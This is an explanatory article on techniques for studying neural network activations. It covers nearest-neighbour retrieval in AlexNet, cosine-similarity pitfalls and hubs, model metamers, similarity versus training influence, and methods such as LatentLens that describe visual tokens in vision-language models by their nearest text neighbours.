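# Explaining neural network activations with nearest neighbours, dimensionality reduction, top-activating inputs and occlusion

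## What activations are and four ways to study them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the kinds of steps and the training procedure, and training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers on which the output depends. The network's activations are the intermediate results of the arithmetic. Anyone with access to the network can record them, but they come without labels. If the input is a photograph of a dog, a person reading a list of 4,096 activations can't tell how they relate to the dog. Interpretability is the study of what networks have learned and why they produce the outputs they do.

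Four of the field's simplest techniques are nearest-neighbour retrieval, which finds inputs with similar activations; dimensionality reduction, which plots activations as points on a plane; collecting top-activating examples, the inputs for which one number inside the network is highest; and occlusion, which hides part of an input to see what changes. Krishna's *Lecture 8* (University of Washington, 2025) and Selvaraju's lecture *Visualizing CNNs* (Georgia Tech) both cover all four, using image classifiers as the example.

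### From an image to activation vectors

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers. In AlexNet, the 2012 classifier behind many of Krishna's examples, the input has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. The output is 1,000 scores, one for each object category. Each layer between input and output computes new numbers from the results of the layer before. A unit is one of these numbers, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. The activations of all the units in a layer on one input form an activation vector. We can treat this vector as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, which lets us describe two inputs as close together or far apart.

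Most layers of an image classifier like AlexNet are convolutional. To compute one unit, the network takes a small patch of the previous layer, multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. The weights form a filter, and the network applies the same one at every position in the image. The units that share a filter make up a channel. If the filter matches vertical edges, the channel is a grid of numbers that are high wherever the image has a vertical edge. The fifth convolutional layer in Krishna's example has 128 channels of 13 by 13 units, or 21,632 units altogether.

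The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can affect it. For a unit in AlexNet's first layer, this is a square of 11 by 11 pixels, the size of the filter. Receptive fields grow with depth. If a network's first two layers use 3 by 3 filters and move them one step at a time, a unit in the second layer depends on 5 by 5 pixels. The units in AlexNet's last layers before the output are not arranged in a grid, and each depends on the whole image. The layer just before the class scores has one unit for each of the 4,096 numbers mentioned above.

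First-layer weights can be read directly, because the filters apply to colour values and can be shown as small colour pictures. Filters in higher layers apply to the channels below them, and Krishna describes pictures of their weights as "not that interesting". Researchers therefore study activations to see what units do on real inputs.

### From a sentence to hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector for each token in a large table called the embedding matrix (*Towards Interpreting Language Models*, 2024). At this stage, "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

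The layers then revise the vectors. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer (or block) has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. If h is the current vector for a token, the update is, leaving out some rescaling:

h′ = h + Attention(h and the vectors of other tokens)

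h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

This running vector is the token's hidden state. It is also called the residual stream, because each part adds its output to what is already there. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this property to break the hidden state into separate contributions. A ten-token sentence in a twelve-layer model yields 120 hidden states, one for each token after each layer, so anyone who refers to "the activation vector of a sentence" has to specify which token and layer it comes from, or how several vectors were combined.

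Inside the MLP there is another, usually longer, list of numbers. The standard form is

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. *Emergent Specialization* (2025), a study of language models, uses "neuron" for the entries of the middle list, σ(W₁x + b₁). Usage varies, however. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that the word can mean a single dimension of any activation vector, and Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of over 300 works, apply it to single positions in a convolutional channel as well.

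Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the entries of the middle list are natural candidates for having their own meanings, because σ acts on each one separately. No such operation singles out the coordinates of the hidden state. Its axes could be rotated, and the surrounding weights adjusted to match, with the computation essentially unchanged, so there is less reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

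### Directions, polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

A direction is a weighted combination of units. Projecting an activation vector onto a direction means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products, which gives one number. If a layer with three units has activations (2, −1, 3) and the direction has weights (0.6, 0, 0.8), the projection is 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. A single unit corresponds to the direction with weight 1 on that unit and 0 on the others. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions, so that the projection onto a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues cite successes and counterexamples and regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

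A polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A 1,000-dimensional space has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network may use these extra directions to represent more concepts than it has units, so that each unit helps represent many concepts. This remains a hypothesis, since polysemantic units can also arise in networks with enough units to give each concept its own. Räuker and colleagues warn that interpretations of polysemantic units are more likely to be wrong or incomplete.

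Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get past the problem. An SAE is a second network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. It converts each vector h into a longer list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h as a sum of directions weighted by those coefficients. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, and λ sets how heavily large coefficients count against the result. The directions that the SAE learns are SAE features, and many of them have a clearer meaning than single units do. They are not a unique inventory of the network's concepts, though: Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features.

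### The four techniques

In nearest-neighbour retrieval, the researcher fixes a network, a layer and a query, such as a photograph, then compares the query's activation vector with those of other inputs in a stored collection, called the reference pool. A common way to compare two vectors is by straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. The researcher ranks the pool by similarity to the query and looks at what the closest inputs have in common with it.

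Dimensionality reduction also uses a fixed network and layer, but it compares many inputs at once. The researcher records an activation vector for each input, and an algorithm reduces each vector to two or three coordinates that can be plotted. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the vectors onto the few directions along which they vary most. t-SNE, a more complex method, arranges the points so that close neighbours in the original space tend to stay close in the plot. Both methods discard most of the numbers, and the plot depends on what they discard. The practice is older than modern deep learning. By 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman had applied PCA to the hidden states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word.

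To collect top-activating examples, researchers choose a single unit, channel or direction, run many inputs through the network and record the activation on each. The inputs with the highest activations are the evidence for what it responds to. For a convolutional unit, they usually crop each image to the receptive field, since nothing outside it can affect the activation. The method cannot find anything that is missing from the inputs used, a limit that Räuker and colleagues attribute to every method that relies on a dataset.

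Occlusion hides different parts of one input, keeping the network fixed, and measures the change in an output or a chosen unit. In Krishna's example, masking part of a photograph lowers the probability of "elephant" from 0.95 to 0.75. Repeating this with the mask in many positions produces a map of the regions that most affect the score, but it requires a full run of the network for each position. Selvaraju calls the method "very expensive" but "faithful", since the scores are the network's actual responses to the altered images, while faster methods rely on approximations.

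### How far a finding reaches

Some results from these techniques concern one unit and others a whole layer, so it is easy to state them too broadly. A list of top-activating examples may show that a unit responds to dog faces, but not whether fifty other units in the layer do the same. Conversely, a map of activation vectors may separate dogs from cats even though no single unit does, because the difference lies along a direction that combines hundreds of units.

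The methods also differ in how many inputs they cover. An occlusion map describes one photograph, and the same classifier may depend on the trunk in one picture of an elephant and on the savannah in the next. Top-activating examples come from a search through perhaps millions of inputs, but researchers look at only the handful that activate the unit most. These examples don't show what the unit does at moderate activations, where most of its non-zero values may lie.

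### Observing and intervening

Evidence about activations can be correlational or causal. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) defines evidence as correlational if some internal quantity rises when a property is present and falls when it is absent. For causal evidence, changing only that quantity must change the output as the claim predicts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If a layer's activations differ between the requests the model refuses and those it answers, an observer can predict refusals from that layer. But the layer need not cause the refusals, because earlier layers may compute something else that affects both the layer's activations and the refusals.

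Such gaps occur in practice. A simple classifier can read properties such as a word's part of speech from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model. Researchers tested how much BERT relied on such properties by removing them from the hidden states and measuring the effect on its word predictions. Joshi and colleagues note that the accuracy with which a classifier could read a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines models that process strings of brackets. Models in which attention followed the nesting of the brackets tended to apply a nesting rule to unfamiliar strings, yet blocking that attention pattern could make them follow the rule more closely. The pattern was still a good predictor of which models would use the rule, so a correlation can be useful even when the obvious causal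 explanation is false.

Nearest-neighbour retrieval, dimensionality reduction and top-activating examples provide only correlational evidence, because all three run the network unchanged and then compare or sort its activations. If the later layers gave a unit zero weight, it would have no influence on the output, but its top-activating examples would be the same, and so would every neighbour list and map that included it. Many networks do contain units that can be deleted with no loss of performance. Comparing different inputs does not isolate a cause either, because two photographs usually differ in subject, background and lighting all at once, and any of these could explain a difference in activation. Räuker and colleagues recommend treating interpretations as hypotheses that still need a test.

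Occlusion is an intervention because the researcher changes one region of the input and keeps the rest the same. If the score for "elephant" drops, the change to that region caused the drop. But occlusion doesn't explain how, because the change shifts thousands of activations across the network's layers, and the score reflects all of them. Measuring a unit instead of the output shows that the region affects the unit, but doesn't show whether the unit affects the classification.

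Testing an internal step requires a change inside the network. In ablation, researchers replace a unit's activation, for example with zero or its average value, run the remaining layers as usual and measure the effect on the output. If a unit detects dogs and the classifier relies on it, ablating it should make the classifier worse at recognising dogs. A related method, activation patching, inserts the value that the unit took on a different input. Neither method is conclusive, because the size of the effect depends on the replacement value, and a unit that normally contributes may seem unimportant if other units carry the same information.

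## Nearest neighbours in AlexNet's last hidden layer

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) and used nearest-neighbour retrieval to examine what the network had learned. They had trained it on 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection. People had sorted these photographs by subject into 1,000 categories of roughly 1,000 photographs each.

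The experiment used AlexNet's last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units and comes just before the class scores. The researchers recorded this layer's activation vector for each of five test photographs not used in training. For each photograph, they then found the six training photographs whose activation vectors were closest to its own in Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The neighbours of an elephant were other elephants and the neighbours of a dog were other dogs, in various poses.

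Most of these neighbours were not close to the test photograph when the same distance formula was applied to raw pixels, which give about 150,000 colour values per image. If an elephant turns round or stands further to the left, thousands of pixels change and the distance becomes large. A photograph with a grey boulder where the elephant was may be closer to the original. Krizhevsky and colleagues mention a similar problem with systems that learn to compress raw pixels without using labels, which tend to retrieve images with similar patterns of edges, whether or not they show the same subject.

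The result suggests that AlexNet's last hidden layer depends much less than the pixels do on pose and position, and much more on the kind of object. This is what we should expect from the layer's place in the network. Each class score is a weighted sum of the 4,096 activations plus a constant. If two images have activation vectors u and v, and w is the list of weights for "elephant", their elephant scores differ by

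|w · (u − v)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖u − v‖

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Images with very close vectors therefore get very similar scores. The reverse doesn't follow. Since 4,096 activations feed only 1,000 scores, there are at least 3,096 independent directions in which the vector can move without changing any score. Differences along these directions affect who is whose neighbour but have no effect on the classification.

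The paper shows examples of neighbours, with more in its supplement, but does not report how often they belonged to the right category. The neighbours also depend on the set of images searched, which here held only ImageNet's training photographs.

The experiment doesn't show what any single unit responds to. The distance adds up differences over all 4,096 units, so we can't tell from a neighbour list whether one unit detects elephants or the information is spread over hundreds. Rotating the whole space would replace each unit with a mixture of the original ones, but every distance, and so every neighbour list, would stay the same.

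### Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

For two vectors u and v with d entries, the Euclidean distance is

‖u − v‖ = √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (u_d − v_d)²)

A common alternative, especially for language models, is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so the nearest vector by cosine similarity may not be the nearest by Euclidean distance. Suppose the query is (3, 4) and the pool contains (4, 3) and (6, 8). The vector (4, 3) is nearer by Euclidean distance, but (6, 8) has the higher cosine similarity because it is the query multiplied by two.

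Giving all three vectors a third coordinate of 50 doesn't change the Euclidean distances, because the vectors don't differ in that coordinate, but it reverses the cosine ranking.

| Vector in the pool | Euclidean distance from the query | Cosine similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| (6, 8) | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| (4, 3, 50) | 1.41 | 0.9996 |
| (6, 8, 50) | 5.00 | 0.9952 |

All the vectors now point almost along the third axis, and the third coordinate contributes about 99% of the cosine similarity between (3, 4, 50) and (4, 3, 50). A large coordinate can also dominate Euclidean distance if it varies between vectors. If the third coordinate of (4, 3, 50) were 60 instead, its distance from the query would be 10.1, and the nearest neighbour would be (6, 8, 50), at a distance of 5.

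### Dominant coordinates in language models

Real language models have coordinates like this. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four transformer models whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. They recorded hidden states for 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and sampled 500,000 random pairs. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed at least 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's final layer, the leading coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged close to zero.

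A large constant would raise all similarities without necessarily changing their order much, so the researchers also tested whether these coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions, affected the differences between pairs. After they deleted the top coordinate, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's final layer, and under 5% in BERT's second-to-last layer. Most of the pairs that had ranked as most similar no longer did, although only one of 768 coordinates had been removed. Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions. Word2Vec and GloVe, older systems that give each word one fixed vector, did not have this problem.

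Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the dominant coordinates affected the models' word predictions enough to justify their weight in cosine similarity. They set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Many of the dominant coordinates responded to full stops or to the first position in the text, so two tokens could be close neighbours merely because each came first in its passage.

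A simple correction is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean over a large sample and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary on the same scale. The researchers compared the models' similarities with people's ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardisation improved the agreement in nearly every layer. Late layers, which had seemed to lose information about word meaning, then agreed with the ratings about as well as middle layers did. Subtracting the mean alone often helped, but it failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also varied widely.

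In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) kept the simpler correction, subtracting the mean before computing cosine similarities between the hidden states for 5,000 nouns in eight newer language models. They compared these similarities with the models' behaviour. In one task, they gave a model a word and 16 candidates and asked it to choose the two most closely related to that word. The patterns of choices helped to predict hidden-state similarities for words held out of the analysis, even after allowing for predictions from other language models. Similarity between hidden states can therefore carry information about how a model uses words. But given the earlier results for GPT-2 and XLNet, subtracting the mean does not guarantee that the whole vector contributes to the cosine similarity.

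### The scale of learned coordinates

A coordinate can dominate because of its scale, and in some models that scale is arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They analysed recommender systems that learn a vector, or embedding, for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

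Suppose a recommender system represents two films by the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 10, every dot product between a user and a film stays the same, so the system makes the same recommendations. But the films' vectors are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Rescaling the second coordinate instead would also leave the recommendations unchanged, but the similarity would be −0.98.

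The training penalty on large numbers determines whether this freedom remains. With a penalty on the combined predictions, any such rescaling is an equally good solution, and one extreme rescaling makes each item similar only to itself. With separate penalties on the user and item vectors, the cosine similarities are unique, although Steck and colleagues note that they may not be the most meaningful ones. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups. Three reasonable choices of scale gave very different results for which items belonged together.

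Their proofs cover only linear models, but AlexNet's last hidden layer allows a similar rescaling. Because its units replace negative results with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 makes its activation ten times larger on every image. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then keeps the class scores the same, but the unit contributes a hundred times as much to the squared Euclidean distance. AlexNet's training penalised large weights, which favours some scales over others, but the penalty was meant to improve the classifier, not to make distances meaningful.

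*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) is a reply to Steck and colleagues. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the warning for models trained on dot products but argues that the problem disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1. For such vectors,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity always rank neighbours in the same order. AlexNet's activation vectors have no fixed length, so this defence doesn't apply to them.

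### Hubs

Even with a sensible measure, some items may be neighbours of a great many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call these points hubs. For each point x in a dataset, they count N_k(x), the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k is always k, because each point has k nearest neighbours, but how evenly N_k is distributed across the points changes with the number of dimensions.

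The researchers generated 10,000 random points, with each coordinate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and counted how many other points had each one among their five nearest neighbours. In 3 dimensions, the counts clustered around 5. In 20 and 100 dimensions, the distribution had a long tail, because a few points were neighbours of very many others, while some were neighbours of hardly any. The skewness, which measures lopsidedness and is zero for a symmetrical distribution, was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100.

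Part of the reason is geometrical. If μ is the mean of the data, the average squared distance from a point x to the rest is

‖x − μ‖² + the total variance of the data

Points near the mean are therefore closer, on average, to the other points. This hardly matters in a few dimensions, because every point has some neighbours much closer than average. But the distances between pairs become nearly equal in many dimensions, so being slightly closer is enough to put a central point on many nearest-neighbour lists.

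Radovanović and colleagues also found hubs in real data. Across 50 datasets, the correlation between the number of dimensions and the skewness was 0.62. The effect was weaker than in the simulation because real data often have fewer effective dimensions than coordinates. They estimated that one dataset with 216 coordinates varied in only about eight independent ways. AlexNet's 4,096 activations probably also have far fewer effective dimensions, so the size of the problem has to be measured case by case.

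Hubs can mislead researchers, who usually look for something that a query and its neighbour have in common. A hub might be on the list for a dog, a ship and a mushroom, so any feature it shares with one of them may be a coincidence. Five queries are too few to reveal hubs, which can be found by counting how often each image is retrieved over thousands of queries.

### Model metamers

The photographs that AlexNet places close together look alike to people, but two inputs can be close in the last hidden layer without looking alike. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) report many such cases in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In research on perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural image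 or sound, though the two may be very different.

To make one, the researchers recorded a layer's activations on a photograph, then started from an image of random noise. They repeatedly adjusted the noise image's pixels to bring its activations closer to the photograph's, while keeping the network's weights fixed. They accepted the result only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than two random training images' activations match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. The activations in later layers also matched, since each later layer computes its activations from the matched layer.

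People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They usually recognised the object in metamers from early layers, but their accuracy was close to chance for the last layers, where many of the images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard image classifiers in the main experiments. Results were similar for networks trained without category labels and for two speech-recognition networks.

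One possible explanation was that image classifiers rely on texture more than people do. Training on images with altered textures reduces that reliance, but it didn't make the metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training helped. In this method, researchers make small changes to the training images that cause the network to fail, then train it to give the correct label anyway. The metamers of networks trained this way, including versions of AlexNet, were easier to recognise, but still much harder than ordinary photographs.

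A network that reduces 150,000 numbers to 4,096 must lose some information, so many different images must have almost the same activation vector. The experiment shows that some of these images are unrecognisable to people. Nearest-neighbour retrieval doesn't find them because the reference pool contains only photographs. An elephant photo's nearest neighbour in the pool may be another elephant, even though an image that looks like noise would be closer if the pool included it.

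Conversely, changes too small for a person to notice can alter a network's classification, so two images that look identical may have quite different activation vectors in the last layers.

### Similarity and influence

AlexNet's neighbours came from its own training set, but the network did not label the test photograph "elephant" by looking them up. Its training photographs affect how it classifies an image only through the weights. A nearest-neighbour classifier works differently, storing its training examples and copying the label of the closest ones. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) calls similar examples a very natural explanation for such a system, but points out that people can also offer them for models that make predictions in some other way.

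The influence of a training example is the difference that its presence in the training set makes. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, give the standard definition. If θ stands for the weights after training on everything, θ₋ᵢ for the weights after training on everything except example i, and L for the model's error on a test input z, then

influence of i on z = L(z; θ₋ᵢ) − L(z; θ)

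A positive value means that the error on z would have been larger without example i.

A photograph's similarity to the query can be unrelated to its influence on the network. If the reference pool includes a photograph that AlexNet never trained on, that photograph may be the query's nearest neighbour even though its influence is exactly zero. A training photograph may also have had almost no influence, because hundreds of similar elephants would have had the same effect on the network. Conversely, an elephant mislabelled as a rhinoceros could have moved the boundary between the two categories without closely resembling the query.

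Measuring a training image's influence directly means retraining the network without it. AlexNet took five to six days to train, so doing this for each of its 1.2 million images would have taken more than 16,000 years on the same hardware. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, researchers therefore use influence functions, which estimate the effect of counting one example slightly more in training. The estimate uses gradients, lists of numbers that describe how the error on an example would change if the network's weights changed slightly.

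Hanawa and colleagues used three tests to compare similarity measures with influence functions and other gradient-based measures on image, text and tabular data. The first test checks whether the ranking of training examples changes when a network with random weights replaces the trained one, as it should if the ranking depends on what the model has learned. The second checks whether the top-ranked example belongs to the class the model predicted for the query. For the third, they randomly merged the original classes into two, trained a model on the merged classes, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the query.

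| Measure | Depends on training? | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw inputs | No | 62% | 64% |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Yes | 88% | 63% |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | Yes | 89% | 64% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |

These results partly support Krizhevsky and colleagues' method. Neighbours in the last hidden layer reflect what the network has learned, and they usually belong to the predicted class. But after the classes were merged, these neighbours matched the original class no better than neighbours in the raw inputs did, although the results varied widely between experiments. The last hidden layer seems to be a good guide to distinctions between training labels, but a poorer guide to distinctions within a label.

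Influence functions did badly on the class tests because a few training examples had very large gradients and ranked at the top for many queries, whatever the query's class. The rankings may still have been right about influence, since an influential example can belong to another class and the class tests measure whether an explanation would seem plausible to a user. None of the three tests involved removing an example and retraining the model, so they don't show that a similar example influenced a prediction.

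Newer studies have made that comparison for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) tests several ways of finding the training images that influenced a generated image, by removing the images each method selects and measuring the effect. Some methods ranked the training images by visual similarity alone, using vectors from the general-purpose image networks CLIP and DINO. Their top choices looked plausible but did relatively poorly on the removal test. Because these vectors came from separate networks, the result doesn't show how well the generator's own activations would do.

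*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), however, gives some evidence that similarity can be a useful clue to influence, depending on the model and how similarity is measured. Its method selected training images that looked more like the generated image than those selected using CLIP. When the researchers removed the images its method had selected and retrained the generator from the same random starting point, the output changed markedly. This removal test, rather than the similarity, supports the causal claim.

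*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models that can accompany an output with similar training texts, found by comparing the model's internal vectors. The paper claims only that these texts are similar to the output in the model's representation, and notes that they may not have influenced the output.

Other researchers test influence on a component small enough to retrain. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) studies networks that recognise individual animals in photographs. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read a biological concept from a network's activation vectors. For each animal in turn, they then removed all its images, refitted the classifier and measured how well it could still detect the concept. This directly measures each animal's influence on the classifier, but not on the network that supplied the vectors.

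## Visual tokens described by their nearest text neighbours

AlexNet's nearest neighbours were photographs, like the query. A vision-language model takes in both images and text, so researchers can also describe a piece of an image by finding the words whose vectors lie closest to its own vector.

### From image patches to visual tokens

A common way to build such a model is to join two existing networks. The first, a vision encoder, divides an image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. The second is a language model. Between them, a small network called the connector converts each patch's vector v into a vector of the length that the language model uses for its own tokens:

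p = connector(v)

These converted vectors are visual tokens. The model places them in the same sequence as the text tokens, so attention can carry information from the image to the words. In one experiment in *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) obtained about 575 visual tokens per image.

Often only the connector needs training. Krojer and colleagues built nine models by training a connector for each on captioned photographs while keeping the weights of the vision encoder and the language model fixed. Language models trained only on text could then caption photographs. This may be because the connector turns patches into something like words. If so, the visual token for a patch of a clock tower should lie near the vector for "clock" or "tower".

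### Three reference pools

Three retrieval methods test this idea. Each returns the text whose vectors score highest against a visual token's hidden state. The methods differ mainly in which set of text vectors they search.

EmbeddingLens ranks the vectors in the language model's input embedding matrix, one for each vocabulary token, by their cosine similarity to a visual token. The input embedding matrix is a natural first choice because visual tokens enter the model at the same point as these vectors.

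LogitLens uses the matrix at the output end of the model, which holds a list of weights for each vocabulary token. To predict the next token, a language model takes the dot product of its final hidden state with each list. LogitLens does the same with hidden states from earlier layers and returns the tokens with the highest scores. Because the model uses these weights to predict the next token, LogitLens may return a word that would come next rather than one that describes the patch. For an image that contained the written word "couch", it returned "potato". Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that a word found this way may come from the image, or the language model's own layers may have added it. They therefore compare visual tokens with the input embeddings.

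LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues' method, uses words in context. They ran 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, through the language model and stored hidden states from eight layers, with at most 20 per vocabulary token in each layer. The stored vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" also reflects the tower and the gold, because attention has added information from the earlier words. The search covers all eight layers, so a visual token in one layer can match a word from another.

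### What the LatentLens study found

Krojer and colleagues applied the three methods to their nine models and to six that other groups had released. They sampled 100 patches and retrieved the five nearest words for each at several layers. GPT-5 judged the words. It received the five words, the image with a red box around the patch and its immediate surroundings, and a close-up of the box. It could accept a word that named something visible in the box, expressed a related idea, or named something elsewhere in the image. A visual token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 accepted at least one of its five words.

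To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance. Here chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement, so

κ = (0.844 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.68

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Averaged over the 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with LogitLens. The two older methods also varied more. EmbeddingLens reached 34–62% in models built on the language model OLMo, but stayed below 20% in those built on Qwen2. LogitLens scored under 25% in the early layers of all nine trained models, then rose to 60–80% in the late layers of the OLMo models. Results for four of the nine show how far the methods can disagree:

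| Language model and vision encoder | Interpretable with LogitLens | Interpretable with LatentLens | Caption quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 and SigLIP | 7.1% | 62.3% | 6.95 |
| LLaMA3 and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 77.4% | 4.46 |
| Qwen2 and SigLIP | 10.8% | 74.3% | 6.77 |
| OLMo and CLIP | 34.3% | 72.3% | 6.60 |

In the model combining LLaMA3 and DINOv2, a researcher using only LogitLens would have concluded that hardly any visual tokens correspond to words, yet LatentLens found acceptable words for most of them. A visual token may therefore seem uninterpretable because the pool of candidate neighbours lacks a good match, not because its representation has no meaning that words can describe.

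The way of comparing vectors also matters. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) multiplied each hidden state by another matrix before applying LogitLens's output weights. They built this matrix from the attention heads (separate parts of the attention step) that the model needs to read words in images. Fitting words then appeared at layer 0, where plain LogitLens returned mostly noise. In LLaVA-NeXT-34B, one of the models in which LatentLens had done worst, the new method scored 40.5 percentage points higher than LatentLens with the same GPT-5 judge.

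In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced LatentLens's low scores in that model and two others to hubs among the stored vectors. Standardising each coordinate removed the hubs, and the scores then stayed at roughly 50–80% in every layer.

### Pool size and matching layers

LatentLens does not need a very large pool. In three of the models, the full pool made 71.6% of visual tokens interpretable, a random tenth of it 72.5%, a hundredth 67.3% and a thousandth 58.4%. The smallest sample held a few thousand vectors, far fewer than the number of tokens in a language model's vocabulary, so LatentLens's advantage doesn't come from having more candidates. But a smaller pool makes the descriptions less precise, because there are fewer contexts to match.

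Unexpectedly, visual tokens that had just entered the language model were usually closest to word representations from its middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16, rather than layers near the input. Krojer and colleagues found this in all 15 models and call it the Mid-Layer Leap.

The length of the vectors may be part of the explanation. Visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times longer than text tokens, so what a layer adds barely changes their direction. In the models with fixed language models, visual tokens often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their starting vectors through the middle layers, while the similarity for text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Visual tokens seem to arrive in a form that text reaches only after several layers. This would also explain why EmbeddingLens finds fewer matches, since its pool holds words without any context.

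Fan and colleagues tested this in the model LLaVA-1.5 by inserting the visual tokens at a later layer and retraining. Inserting them at layer 5 gave an average benchmark score of 53.3, compared with 52.7 for the original model. The early layers therefore contribute little to processing the image, at least in that model.

### Fits by chance

A high score can also mislead, because some vector in the pool must be the closest even if a visual token carries no information about the image. Fan and colleagues found visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 that were almost identical for every image. The input embeddings nearest to two groups of them were "igh" and "jav". These fragments are obviously meaningless, but if the pool came from captions, the nearest word might be "background", which fits part of almost any photograph.

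Five tries raise the odds further. If each retrieved word had a 10% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, at least one would pass in

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

of cases. With a 20% chance per word, the figure would be 67%, about the same as LatentLens's average. The judge's instructions were lenient, since a word could pass by describing a mood, an activity or an object in another part of the image.

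LatentLens has an advantage because its pool comes from Visual Genome's descriptions of photographs. "Black", "white" and "foreground" were among the most frequent neighbours. Vocabulary tables also contain word fragments and pieces of computer code, which rarely describe a photograph. LatentLens can complete a fragment from its sentence, turning "elf" into "belfry", while the other two methods return the fragment. Some of the gap between 68% and 24% may therefore come from differences in the words each method can return.

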